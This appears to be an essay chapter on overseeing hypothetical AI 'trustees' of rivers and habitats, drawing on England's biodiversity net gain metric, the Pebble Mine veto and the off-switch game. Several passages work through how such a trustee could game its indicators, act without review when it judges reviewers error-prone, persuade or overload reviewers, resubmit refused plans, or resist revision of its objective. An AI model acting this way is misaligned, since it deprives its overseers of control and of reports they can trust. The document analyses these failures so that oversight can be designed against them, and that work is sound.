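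Prohibitions can also conflict. In a drought, the snail in the fen and a rare fish downstream might need the same water, so any decision the trustee made, including doing nothing, could wipe out one of them. A list of irreplaceable species doesn't rank them. The trustee should report the conflict early, while there may still be time to bring in water or move some of the fish, and leave the choice to people.

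## Several indicators: England's biodiversity metric

Most habitats are replaceable, and officials who allow building on them need a way to compare the loss with the gain that a developer promises. England does this with a formula that combines several indicators into "biodiversity units". Since 2024, most new developments there have had to raise the number of units by at least 10%, a policy called biodiversity net gain.

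### Scoring a field

An assessor divides the land into patches of habitat and scores each patch for distinctiveness, condition and location. Defra, the UK environment department, explains the scores in *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024). Distinctiveness, which reflects how rare and valuable a type of habitat is, runs from 0 for concrete to 8 for the most threatened types. Condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Location adds 15% if the planned work matches a published local strategy for restoring nature.

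New habitat may fail and usually takes years to develop, so the formula discounts it. The difficulty multiplier falls from 1 for the easiest habitats to 0.1 for the hardest. The time multiplier takes off 3.5% for each year the habitat needs to reach its target condition.

units before = area × distinctiveness × condition × location

units after = area × distinctiveness × condition × location × difficulty × time

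A hypothetical developer owns a 4-hectare cereal field. Cereal crops have a distinctiveness of 2 and a fixed condition score of 1, so the field is worth 8 units and the developer needs 8.8. Buildings and roads will cover 3 hectares, which will then score nothing. The developer plans a medium-value grassland, with a distinctiveness of 4, on the remaining hectare. According to the official tables in *Statutory biodiversity metric including small sites*, this grassland is easy to create and takes five years to reach moderate condition.

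1 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.837 = 6.7 units

The developer is 2.1 units short and can pay another landowner to make up the difference. If the landowner's site is in a neighbouring district, a further multiplier of 0.75 applies, so the landowner has to produce 2.8 units. If the site is farther away, the multiplier is 0.5 and the landowner has to produce 4.2 units.

The developer could instead promise that the grassland will reach good condition in ten years, which brings the hectare to 8.4 units. If the local strategy also marks that hectare for new grassland, it counts for 9.7 units. The development then records a gain of 21%, although three quarters of the field is under concrete. That might be fair, since a cereal field supports little wildlife. But the gain depends on a forecast about grass that nobody has sown yet, and the person who makes the forecast usually works for the developer.

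### What earns the most units

Each multiplier has a sensible purpose, but together they can favour an easier habitat over a more threatened one. Lowland meadow is among England's most threatened grasslands and has the top distinctiveness score of 8. It is hard to create (a multiplier of 0.33) and takes 15 years to reach good condition (0.586), so a new hectare earns 4.6 units, compared with 8.4 for the easier grassland. This is reasonable as an estimate of the average result, because many attempts to create a meadow will fail. But an AI trustee that maximised units would hardly ever attempt one. The trading rules require a developer who destroys a rare habitat to replace it with the same kind, but only up to the point of no net loss. The extra 10% can come from any habitat in the same broad class, such as the class of habitats measured by area.

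The location bonus has a larger loophole. Defra's *The statutory biodiversity metric* (2024) says the bonus encourages work where it will add most value to wildlife. Once a local strategy exists, assessors must score the land's location at 1 before the work, and may score it at 1.15 after the work if it fits the strategy. When a developer improves a habitat instead of replacing it, the formula applies the bonus to the whole patch, including the value it already had. A 10-hectare grassland worth 80 units therefore rises to 92 before the improvement itself is counted. A capable optimizer would look for the smallest improvement that qualifies and make it across as much mapped land as possible.

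Condition scores can also reward harmful management. Grassland loses marks if scattered scrub, bare ground and certain unwanted plants cover more than 5% of it. Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025), in *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, point out that this gives managers a reason to remove scrub and bare ground, which many insects need.

### Do the units track wildlife?

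Duffus and her colleagues tested the metric on ground-dwelling invertebrates, mainly at grassland sites in and around Oxfordshire. On 14 patches in 2022 and 22 in 2023, they sank cups into the soil to trap beetles, spiders, slugs and similar animals. Patches with higher scores per hectare did not have significantly more animals in any of the four sampling periods, though the result for May 2023 was close to significant (p = 0.06). They did not have significantly more species either (p = 0.59 for all ground invertebrates in 2023). The traps caught seven nationally scarce species, which turned up about as often on low-scoring land as on high-scoring land.

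The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a slight effect reliably, but argue that planners use the metric one site at a time, so differences between its levels should be visible even in a small sample. This seems right for practical purposes, because a relationship too weak to detect across 22 fields would be little help to an official deciding about one.

Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024), in *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, used long-running wildlife records from 24 sites covering most of the country's land habitats. The sites scored between 2 and 24 units per hectare, the metric's full range. Each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species, so the highest-scoring sites would have roughly a quarter more than the lowest-scoring. Units were not significantly related to any measure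 of birds or butterflies. The bird result is weaker evidence than the plant result, because only eight sites had bird records and the researchers could match units to plants more precisely.

Marshall and her colleagues also cite an earlier study in southern England, by Hawkins and others, which used an older version of the metric and found no consistent relationship between scores and the number of priority species. All three studies compared different places, so none directly tested whether wildlife recovers when a developer raises a site's score.

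This pattern makes sense because assessors identify a habitat mainly from its plants and judge much of its condition from them too. The two scores, distinctiveness and condition, therefore depend heavily on one vegetation survey. Adding a third score from the same survey would probably do little for beetles.

### The case for a simple metric

A planning officer can check the arithmetic of England's metric in an afternoon, and two developers who score the same field should get similar results. Marshall and colleagues note that governments have made such metrics more prescriptive partly because local regulators lacked the capacity to evaluate looser ones. An earlier English version had a multiplier for how well a site connected to other habitats, which is especially important for animals that can't travel far. Natural England, the government's nature adviser, dropped the multiplier because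 users found it too hard to apply. A crude measure that assessors apply consistently may be more useful than a better one they apply inconsistently.

The metric's simplicity is a better reason to use it as a first check than as a target. Defra's own guide calls the units a proxy and warns that they do not replace expert ecological advice. Duffus and colleagues want developers to survey species as well. That would cost more, but without a species survey, a site full of rare insects can get a low baseline score, and developers then compensate too little for building there.

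An AI trustee could handle hundreds of indicators as easily as three, so ease of calculation matters less. But the trustee's overseers still need to understand the score.

### Measuring many things

Some sellers of biodiversity credits measure several indicators. Wauchope and colleagues discuss the difficulties in *What is a unit of nature?* (2024). Carbon markets have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. Nature has no equivalent, so someone has to decide what to measure and how to value one species against another.

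The Wallacea Trust, a British conservation charity, avoids setting an exchange rate between species. Its method measures at least five indicators, converts each to a percentage change, and issues a credit for every 1% rise in the median per hectare. One faulty survey can't distort the median much, but the median can also hide severe declines in a minority of indicators. If the five indicators on one hectare change by +12%, +10%, +6%, −40% and −70%, the median is +6%, which earns six credits, even though the average change is −16%.

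Percentages can also make a small gain look as large as a big one. Going from one pair of owls to two and going from 5,000 beetles to 10,000 are both 100% increases, so a trustee would choose whichever was cheaper.

### What happens to an attribute nobody listed

Even a long list will omit something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what this can lead to. In their model, an agent changes the world on behalf of a person who cares about several attributes of it. The result depends on four conditions:

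- The person values every attribute, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- The agent's goal omits at least one attribute, and always rewards more of those it includes.
- The agent keeps going until it gets the highest score possible.

If the world then settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If any omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could still raise the score by taking a little more from it and using that to increase an attribute that counts, so the state would not be final.

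A river authority has 100 units of water to divide among fish, marsh birds, trees and frogs. The benefit to each is the square root of its share, so the first few units help most. An even split gives

4 × √25 = 20

A trustee scored only on fish, birds and trees gives them a third of the water each.

3 × √33.3 = 17.3

The total has fallen by 13%, and the frogs' share is zero. Whether this is a modest loss depends on how much harm the frogs suffer from losing the last of their share. If the benefit is instead the logarithm of the share, the total falls without limit as the frogs' share approaches zero.

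| Water left for frogs | Total benefit (square root) | Total benefit (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.000001 | 17.3 | −3.3 |

The logarithm fits a case where no number of fish could make up for losing all the frogs. With square roots, each indicator an overseer adds improves the result. A trustee scored on one attribute achieves 10, on two 14.1, on three 17.3 and on all four 20. With logarithms, leaving out any attribute lets the total fall without limit, so a nearly complete list is in the end no safer than a short one.

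A second theorem gives the general condition for losses of this size. It applies when, for every level of benefit, the possible states of the world that reach it form a closed and bounded set. This means that no attribute can go to an extreme without the total benefit eventually falling. Pursuing any incomplete goal can then push the benefit below any level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content, which they give four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Whichever two the designers reward, the overall benefit eventually falls below its starting point.

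Nature doesn't always meet the second condition. Digging a pond helps both frogs and dragonflies, so a trustee scored on frogs would help dragonflies without being told to. Their needs start to conflict when the trustee has made all the improvements that help both, much as the proxy and the true goal diverge when a budget runs out. The starting point matters too. On bare land, where all four attributes begin at zero, even the trustee that ignores frogs raises the benefit from 0 to 17.3. The theorem is more worrying for a trustee that takes over a healthy river, because there is more to lose.

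### Ways to combine the indicators

Designers can change how the indicators combine as well as which ones they include.

| Rule | Intended benefit | How a trustee could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | Every improvement counts | Sacrifice an expensive indicator to raise a cheap one |
| Take the median | Resists one faulty survey | Let almost half the indicators collapse |
| Count only the worst score | No indicator can be sacrificed | Seek an easier scale for the worst indicator, and neglect the rest until they are equally bad |
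| Set a minimum for each | Protects every listed attribute | Let each one sink to just above its minimum |
| Set a target range for each | Removes the reward for excess | Hold conditions artificially steady, or adjust them just before a survey |

England's metric uses more than one of these rules. It multiplies the qualities of each patch of habitat and adds up the results, so better habitat can make up for a smaller area. But it keeps separate accounts for hedgerows and watercourses, and the developer must gain 10% in each account that applies, so no amount of grassland can make up for a lost hedge.

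Minimums work well in the river example if they cover everything. A trustee rewarded only for trees would give them all the water, for a total benefit of 10. If the designers set a minimum of 15 units each for fish, birds and frogs, the trees get 55 and the total is 19.0. If they forget the frogs, the trees get 70 and the total is 16.1. The worst-score rule doesn't protect an unlisted attribute either. With frogs left out, it produces a total of 17.3, the same as adding up the other three scores.

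Target ranges are different because they break the theorem's third condition. A trustee told to keep fish, birds and trees between 20 and 25 units each has no reason to take the frogs' water once those three are within range. This looks like the best rule for most indicators, and it suits ecosystems, where more is often not better; a marsh can have too many deer or too much water. However, a trustee that wanted to be as certain as possible of staying within range might still drain the frogs' pond to keep a reserve of water for the other three.

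### Experiments with several goals at once

AI researchers have tried combining measures when training language models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers roughly as people would. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained groups of reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and in one version they gave each answer the lowest score from any model in the group. Using these scores to pick the best of many answers almost eliminated the decline in true quality that usually occurs under heavy optimization.

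Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic the same year. They found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because sometimes all the models in a group made the same mistake. Groups did better when their models were also pretrained separately. For a trustee, this suggests that ten indicators calculated from one satellite image are much less useful than three from a satellite, a microphone and a person with a net.

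Moskovitz and colleagues, also in 2023, tested something close to a target range. When they combined several rewards for a small dialogue model, each reward stopped tracking quality above a certain level, and that level depended on how the rewards were related. Training the model to hold each reward near its level instead of maximising it prevented the decline in quality. The designers of a trustee would similarly have to consider the range for birds when setting the range for fish.

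Including a range in the objective doesn't guarantee that the system will stay within it. *BioBlue* (2025) gave language models simple text tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it, or keeping two quantities near their targets over many steps. The models generally seemed to understand the task and often began well. In some runs they later began pushing one quantity up without limit, and they seldom recovered. These were small models by current standards, and stronger ones may do better. But the failures came late in long runs, so a short trial of a trustee could easily miss them, and a real trustee would face far more steps.

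### Rotating the indicators

Keeping baselines secret does little against a trustee that can aim at the average of the possibilities. But when overseers draw the indicators at random at year-end, as suggested for forest trustees, they want the trustee to aim at the average. If they draw three of the river's four attributes, each is equally likely to count, so the trustee does best by splitting the water evenly, and the total benefit returns to 20.

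Announcing the rotation in advance would be much worse. The trustee would neglect whichever attribute was left out that year, and a frog population that has died out can't benefit from being included the next year.

Occasional checks also protect less than one might expect. If the overseers score fish, birds and trees every year but frogs in only one random year out of ten, the trustee's best plan gives the frogs 0.3 units of water. Multiplying the frog score by ten whenever it is drawn gives the trustee reason to split the water evenly again, but one wet week during the frog survey could then decide most of the trustee's score for the year. Spreading the survey over several visits would help but would cost more.

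Neither method protects an attribute that isn't on the list. Overseers therefore need people who look for things nobody thought to measure and who are free to report a decline even when it affects no indicator.

### Regular revision by people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can benefit from an agent with an incomplete goal if they change the goal at regular intervals in response to what the agent has done. They also consider goals that refer to the full state of the world, which supports penalising an agent for its wider effects.

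The timing of reviews matters a great deal. Suppose the river starts with an even split, and the trustee moves 5 units of water a year from the frogs to the other three. The total benefit falls from 20 to 19.96 after one year and 19.1 after four, then drops to 17.3 in the fifth, when the frogs have no water left. A yearly review would come early enough, but only if the reviewers took a loss of 0.2% seriously and knew how the frogs were doing, which the trustee's score doesn't measure.

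England revises its formula more slowly than that. The Green Finance Institute's *BNG Roadmap* (July 2024) noted that many aspects of the metric could not change until a statutory review, due in three to five years, because legislation underpins it. Officials can make smaller corrections sooner. The *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides version history* records corrections to the difficulty multipliers for some ponds and working quarries, for example. A slow schedule gives landowners the confidence to invest in habitats that take decades to establish, but a capable optimizer would have years to exploit any loophole it found.

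The government has moved faster in deciding who must use the metric. Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) reports that sites of 0.2 hectares or less have been exempt since 6 August, which by its count removes roughly half of all development sites. In October, the government announced a further exemption for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) objects that this exemption ignores how much wildlife a site has. It cites Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery that is now home to 3,200 species, as an example of what previously developed land can hold. Both groups campaign for nature, but the existence of the exemptions is not in dispute.

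Revision therefore needs its own limits. Overseers should be able to add an indicator or tighten a range quickly, because the theorem suggests that any omission does more harm the longer it lasts. Removing an indicator or loosening a range should take longer and require published reasons, and the trustee should not help choose which indicators to remove. The trustee could still report a misleading indicator, just as it could report an error in the habitat map, but the reviewers should check the claim with a field survey before changing the score.

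## A human veto: wetland permits in the United States

Even if a score is revised often, a revision comes too late to stop a harmful plan that has already passed under the old score. A veto lets a person stop a plan however well it scores. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a veto over wetland permits since 1972 and has used it 14 times.

### Refusing a permit despite compensation

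A developer who wants to put rock, soil or dredged mud into a protected American wetland or river needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. If the project doesn't have to be in a wetland, the Corps presumes that a less damaging site is available until the developer shows otherwise.

Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act lets EPA overrule the Corps if the material would have an "unacceptable adverse effect" on public water supplies, fisheries, wildlife or recreation areas. According to EPA's fact sheet *Veto Authority*, the agency can act before anyone applies for a permit, while an application is pending or after the Corps has issued one. It must first publish its proposal, take public comments and give the developer a chance to remove the problem. EPA also has to prove the harm, and if it does nothing, the Corps' decision stands.

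EPA can veto a permit even when the developer offers compensation. In the 1980s, a company called Pyramid wanted to build a shopping mall on Sweedens Swamp, a wetland of about 50 acres in Massachusetts. It planned to fill or alter 32 acres and offered to create 36 acres of new wetland in a gravel pit elsewhere. The Corps' regional office recommended refusing the permit, but a general at headquarters decided that the new wetland would make up for enough of the loss. EPA vetoed the permit in 1986 because it doubted that the new wetland would succeed and found that a dry site had been available nearby when Pyramid began looking. During the litigation that followed, newspapers reported that Pyramid planned to join a competitor in building a mall on the dry site. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the veto in *Bersani v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1988).

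The Corps authorises about 74,000 activities a year. If that rate has held since 1972, EPA has vetoed fewer than one in 250,000. EPA's *Chronology of CWA Section 404(c) Actions* shows that 11 of the 14 vetoes came before 1991. The law doesn't require such restraint. In *Newport Galleria Group v. Deland* (1985), an earlier case in the Sweedens Swamp dispute, the court found nothing in section 404(c) to suggest that the veto power is extraordinary or highly limited, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary. The law review article *Vetoing Wetland Permits Under Section 404(c) of the Clean Water Act* suggests that EPA may hold back because federal agencies rarely have the power to overrule one another.

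The threat of a veto can also change a developer's plans, so a low count doesn't prove that the veto is weak. When EPA threatened to review Pyramid's permit, the company offered to create more wetland, though it later dropped the offer. A veto also isn't always final. In 1988, EPA prohibited a New Jersey warehouse developer from keeping the fill it had dumped without a permit on most of a 57.5-acre wetland. EPA later proposed to relax the prohibition in return for compensation, and amended the veto in 1995.

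### Sixteen years over Pebble Mine

The Pebble deposit in southwest Alaska holds copper and gold beneath the headwaters of Bristol Bay, whose rivers produce about half the world's sockeye salmon. The project's owner, Northern Dynasty Minerals, planned an open pit that would yield 1.3 billion tons of ore over 20 years. Alaska Native communities, fishing businesses and conservation groups began asking EPA for a veto in May 2010. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Bristol Bay and the Pebble Mine* covers most of what followed.

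| Date | President | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Obama | EPA proposes a veto, and the developer soon wins a court order that halts the process |
| August 2019 | Trump | EPA withdraws the proposal after settling with the developer |
| November 2020 | Trump | The Corps refuses the permit |
| October 2021 | Biden | A court cancels EPA's withdrawal after opponents of the mine sue |
| January 2023 | Biden | EPA issues the final veto |
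| July 2025 | Trump | The government announces that it will defend the veto in court |
| December 2026 | Trump | A federal judge upholds most of the veto |

Hakai Magazine reported that the company's last plan to compensate for the damage would have temporarily preserved more than 45,000 hectares of undisturbed wetland nearby. The 2019 review of offset policies found no evidence of success for this type of offset, which protects habitat that already exists. The Corps rejected the plan, and EPA later found it inadequate too. Northern Dynasty Minerals (2022) called EPA's reasons "baseless". EPA's *Final Determination of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Pursuant to Section 404(c)* (2023) describes the region's fisheries and other natural resources as irreplaceable because they are inseparable from the cultures of the native people who depend on them. On that view, preserving a larger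 area of wetland elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss.

On December 1, 2026, Judge Sharon Gleason upheld three of the four findings behind the veto, according to Alaska Beacon's *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (2026). These findings were that the mine would destroy about 8.5 miles of salmon streams, destroy about 91 miles of the streams that feed them, and alter the flow in 29 more miles. Any one of them is enough to sustain the ban on the company's plan. She rejected the fourth finding, that the mine would cause the loss of 2,108 acres of wetlands and other waters. After EPA issued the veto, the Supreme Court narrowed which wetlands the Clean Water Act covers, and EPA had not determined which of those acres still qualified. The judge has yet to decide how this affects the rest of the veto. The challengers must file their next arguments by December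 22, according to Alaska News' *Judge upholds the EPA's ban on Pebble's mine plan but rejects its wetlands finding* (2026).

The mine therefore remains blocked, but obtaining and defending the veto has taken a lot of work. EPA spent three years on a scientific assessment before proposing the veto, then received more than 670,000 public comments. Alaska is also seeking $700 billion from the federal government for the lost mine, in a case now on hold. An official who has to go through this for every refusal will refuse only in extreme cases.

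Politics delayed the Alaska mine veto for years but has not undone it. Donald Trump's first administration withdrew the proposed veto, but his second defended the final one, even after court rulings had weakened the Clean Water Act and agencies' powers (Willson, 2026, *Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court*). A final decision with a long scientific record seems much harder to abandon than a proposal.

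Governments can also weaken a veto without revoking it. In 2018, the head of EPA ordered staff to draft rules that would end the agency's power to veto a project before anyone applies for a permit or after one is issued, according to the National Law Review, though EPA's fact sheet still lists both powers. The Supreme Court also narrowed the definition of protected wetlands, so the veto no longer covers some land. In March 2026, a senior Army official said that the Corps was "getting out of the business of regulating wetlands", but Bloomberg Law's *Army Corps Wetlands Permitting Continues After Promise to Quit* (2026) found that it was still issuing permits a week later.

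### Citizens' right to sue

A veto doesn't help if its holder refuses to use it. In October 2019, tribal, fishing and conservation groups sued EPA for withdrawing the proposed Pebble veto. A district judge ruled that courts could not review the withdrawal. An appeals court disagreed in 2021 and held that EPA could withdraw such a proposal only if unacceptable harm was unlikely. EPA, by then under a new president, conceded that its withdrawal had not met that standard. Trustees for Alaska's *Court upholds hard-won victory against Pebble mine* (2026) describes how several tribes and conservation groups later joined a court case to defend the final veto.

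Zu Ermgassen and colleagues consider a right to sue essential for nature markets, because regulators face pressure to be lenient and often penalise only the worst breaches. They add that the threat of a lawsuit may make regulators and sellers more careful even if nobody sues. The United States introduced broad rights of this kind in 1970.

Developers can sue too, and Pebble's lawsuit stopped EPA's work from late 2014 until a settlement in 2017. Courts also turn some citizens away. Environmental groups accused a Georgia resort of deceiving the Corps, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to consider reviving their lawsuit (Mehta, 2026, *Justices Decline To Review Scope Of Wetlands Permit Waiver*).

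A right to sue would let citizens challenge an approval that broke an AI trustee's written limits. They would need to see the trustee's proposals and the reasons for each approval. They would also need time, since a capable AI could finish draining a marsh before a court scheduled a hearing. Irreversible work should therefore start only after a waiting period, perhaps 60 days from approval.

### The off-switch game

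Developers usually obey a veto because courts can punish them. An AI trustee might need a different reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied one possible reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting, because the person stops only plans that conflict with the robot's goal.

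Suppose a trustee is 95% sure that a plan is worth +10 to its river, and otherwise it is worth −20.

acting alone: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

waiting for a perfect reviewer: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer refuses a good plan or approves a bad one with probability e, then

waiting: 9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This exceeds 8.5 only if e is below about 9.5%. A trustee that simply maximised its expected result would bypass any reviewer who erred more often than that.

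| Trustee's confidence that the plan is good | Expected value of acting alone | Highest error rate at which it would wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

Whether the trustee waits for its reviewer depends on how confident it is, even if that confidence is misplaced. Suppose the reviewer errs 15% of the time. A trustee that is 95% sure a plan is good will act alone. If such plans are actually good only 80% of the time, acting alone is worth 4.0 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.2. Overconfidence therefore makes the trustee more likely to act without review in the cases where it most needs review.

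### When a refusal is not a mistake

In the original game, the person's wishes define success, so the robot can learn about its goal from a refusal. A river trustee's goal is the good of the river, but the person with the veto may want something else. Suppose she understands the river perfectly and never approves a harmful plan, but refuses 15% of the beneficial ones because farmers need the water. Waiting for her decision is now worth 9.5 × 0.85 = 8.1, so the trustee would choose to act alone. Each refusal may be lawful and fair, but a trustee that counts only benefits to the river will treat it as an error.

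Designers could tell the trustee to value farms as well, but then it would no longer act only for the river. It would be better for the trustee's objective to make approval a condition instead of weighing it against other goals. The trustee would then discard any plan without approval, just as it discards any plan that destroys an irreplaceable fen. A person should also control some physical step, as with the gate at the fen and the human checkpoint that Millard and colleagues want for credits.

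When the veto holder refuses a plan, she should record whether she thinks it would harm the river or thinks other interests should prevail. If she thinks it would harm the river, the trustee should reconsider its estimate. If she thinks other interests should prevail, the trustee should obey without concluding that it was wrong about the river. She might falsely cite harm to the river to avoid criticism, but ecologists could challenge that claim if the record were public.

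### Human authority and human bias

A trustee's plan might be excellent for salmon but flood a road or leave a town short of water, and residents can't vote out an AI system as they can a government. Human authority also limits the damage from a mistaken trustee, especially if copies of it manage many rivers. A trustee can usually propose a refused plan again the next year, but a marsh drained by mistake may never recover.

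Critics can reply that a veto restores the bias that the trustee was supposed to correct. People appoint a trustee for a river because their own decisions have neglected it. If the same people can refuse whatever inconveniences them, the trustee may be limited to uncontroversial projects, such as planting trees on land that nobody wanted. Section 404(c) does little to answer this objection, because it lets an official stop people from damaging nature, whereas a veto over an AI trustee would often let an official stop the trustee from protecting it. A refusal can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a fish species dies out while officials delay removing a dam.

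This reply is a good reason to limit the veto, but a weaker reason to let the trustee ignore it. A trustee that could overrule people whenever it judged them biased would have to judge its own critics. Instead, it could be barred from acting on its own but have the right to publish an objection, with an estimate of how much the refusal will harm the river. Citizens could then ask a court to review the refusal.

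### Overloaded and persuadable reviewers

The Corps authorises 74,000 activities a year, or nearly 300 every working day, far more than EPA could study closely. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues report that regulators of nature markets often have too little money to do their jobs. An AI trustee could add to the load with almost no effort. If it submitted 40 proposals a week to someone able to read ten properly, the other 30 would be skimmed or not read at all.

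A reviewer with plenty of time might still approve a bad plan because the trustee argued for it well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study didn't test officials who review environmental plans, and they may be harder to persuade. But a trustee could learn over several years which arguments worked on a particular reviewer. Requiring approval for every action increases this danger, because persuasion becomes the only way for the trustee to carry out its plans.

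The trustee should therefore submit proposals in a fixed format and have no private conversations with the veto holder. It shouldn't know who will review a proposal, and it shouldn't be trained on its record of past approvals.

An opposing adviser could help with larger plans. AI researchers have proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The researchers hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. One adviser would argue for draining a meadow and the other against, using the same raw data. This would give the reviewer objections she might not have thought of, but she may still side with the better speaker. Rewarding an adviser for winning also gives it a reason to exaggerate. Like a trustee and its AI auditor, the two advisers should not share a model. The debate would be most useful if it identified a disputed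 fact that someone could check, such as whether the meadow floods in spring.

### What silence should mean

Under section 404(c), a permit stands if EPA does not respond, but a developer who hears nothing from the Corps has no permit. An AI trustee's irreversible actions should follow the Corps' rule, with silence meaning refusal. If silence meant approval, the trustee that submits 40 proposals a week could get 30 of them approved unread, and it would have a reason to submit more.

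If silence counts as refusal, the veto holder can block a good plan by ignoring it. A deadline would help if missing it sent the proposal to a deputy instead of approving it. The trustee also needs standing permission for routine work that people could easily undo, such as pulling weeds or moving a temporary fence. Because the trustee might then describe a drainage ditch as maintenance, an outside body should decide which actions the permission covers.

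A refusal also has to last. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad plan 10% of the time, and the trustee submits ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

EPA anticipated this problem at Pebble by restricting future mining proposals with similar or greater effects across about 309 square miles. People can still disagree about what counts as similar. In 2020, EPA ruled on whether its 2008 veto of flood-control pumps in Mississippi covered a revised plan. It reconsidered that ruling a year later under a new president, and in January 2025 it took up the question again for another version of the plan.

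Reviewers should also ask what an approved plan will lead to. In 2022, a committee of the House of Representatives found that Pebble's backers had pretended to want a smaller mine while intending to expand it after approval. The committee relied partly on recordings by investigators who had posed as investors. An AI trustee's overseers could run a similar test more easily by giving a copy of the trustee a simulated approval and seeing what it proposed next.

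Vetoing a single action does not change the objective that produced it. A trustee scored on open water will keep proposing to flood meadows, however often the veto holder refuses. The holder should therefore also be able to suspend the objective and send it back to the overseers for revision. This power needs protection from the trustee, which might otherwise try to preserve its goals by delaying or discouraging the review.

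### Dividing the veto

If three reviewers each independently make the wrong decision 10% of the time, the rule for combining their votes makes a large difference for the plan in the off-switch example.

| Approval needed from | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% | 8.45 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 9.21 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 6.92 |

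Acting alone was worth 8.5, so a trustee choosing by these values would wait only for the majority. Giving every reviewer a veto blocks nearly all bad plans, but also over a quarter of the good ones. At these error rates, it beats a majority only if a bad plan would do at least 170 times as much harm as a good one would do good. Unanimity is therefore better than a majority mainly for work that might destroy something irreplaceable. But if all three reviewers read the same persuasive report, they may make the same mistake, which would remove most of the advantage of having three.

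The company that runs the trustee shouldn't hold the veto, because it profits from keeping the trustee busy and looking successful. A single minister shouldn't hold it either, because a minister could reverse the river's protection after an election. Guardians like the two who act for the Whanganui River are better placed to judge whether a plan would harm the river, but they have less claim to decide how much water a town should give up. An elected council or another body that answers to the public should decide that.

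Either body should be able to stop an irreversible plan, but only the public body should be able to refuse one for reasons unrelated to the river. The public body's members could serve staggered terms so that no single election replaced them all. Pebble's opponents needed the courts to revive a veto that a new administration had dropped, and a two-year wait for a ruling might be too long if a river's trustee acts quickly.
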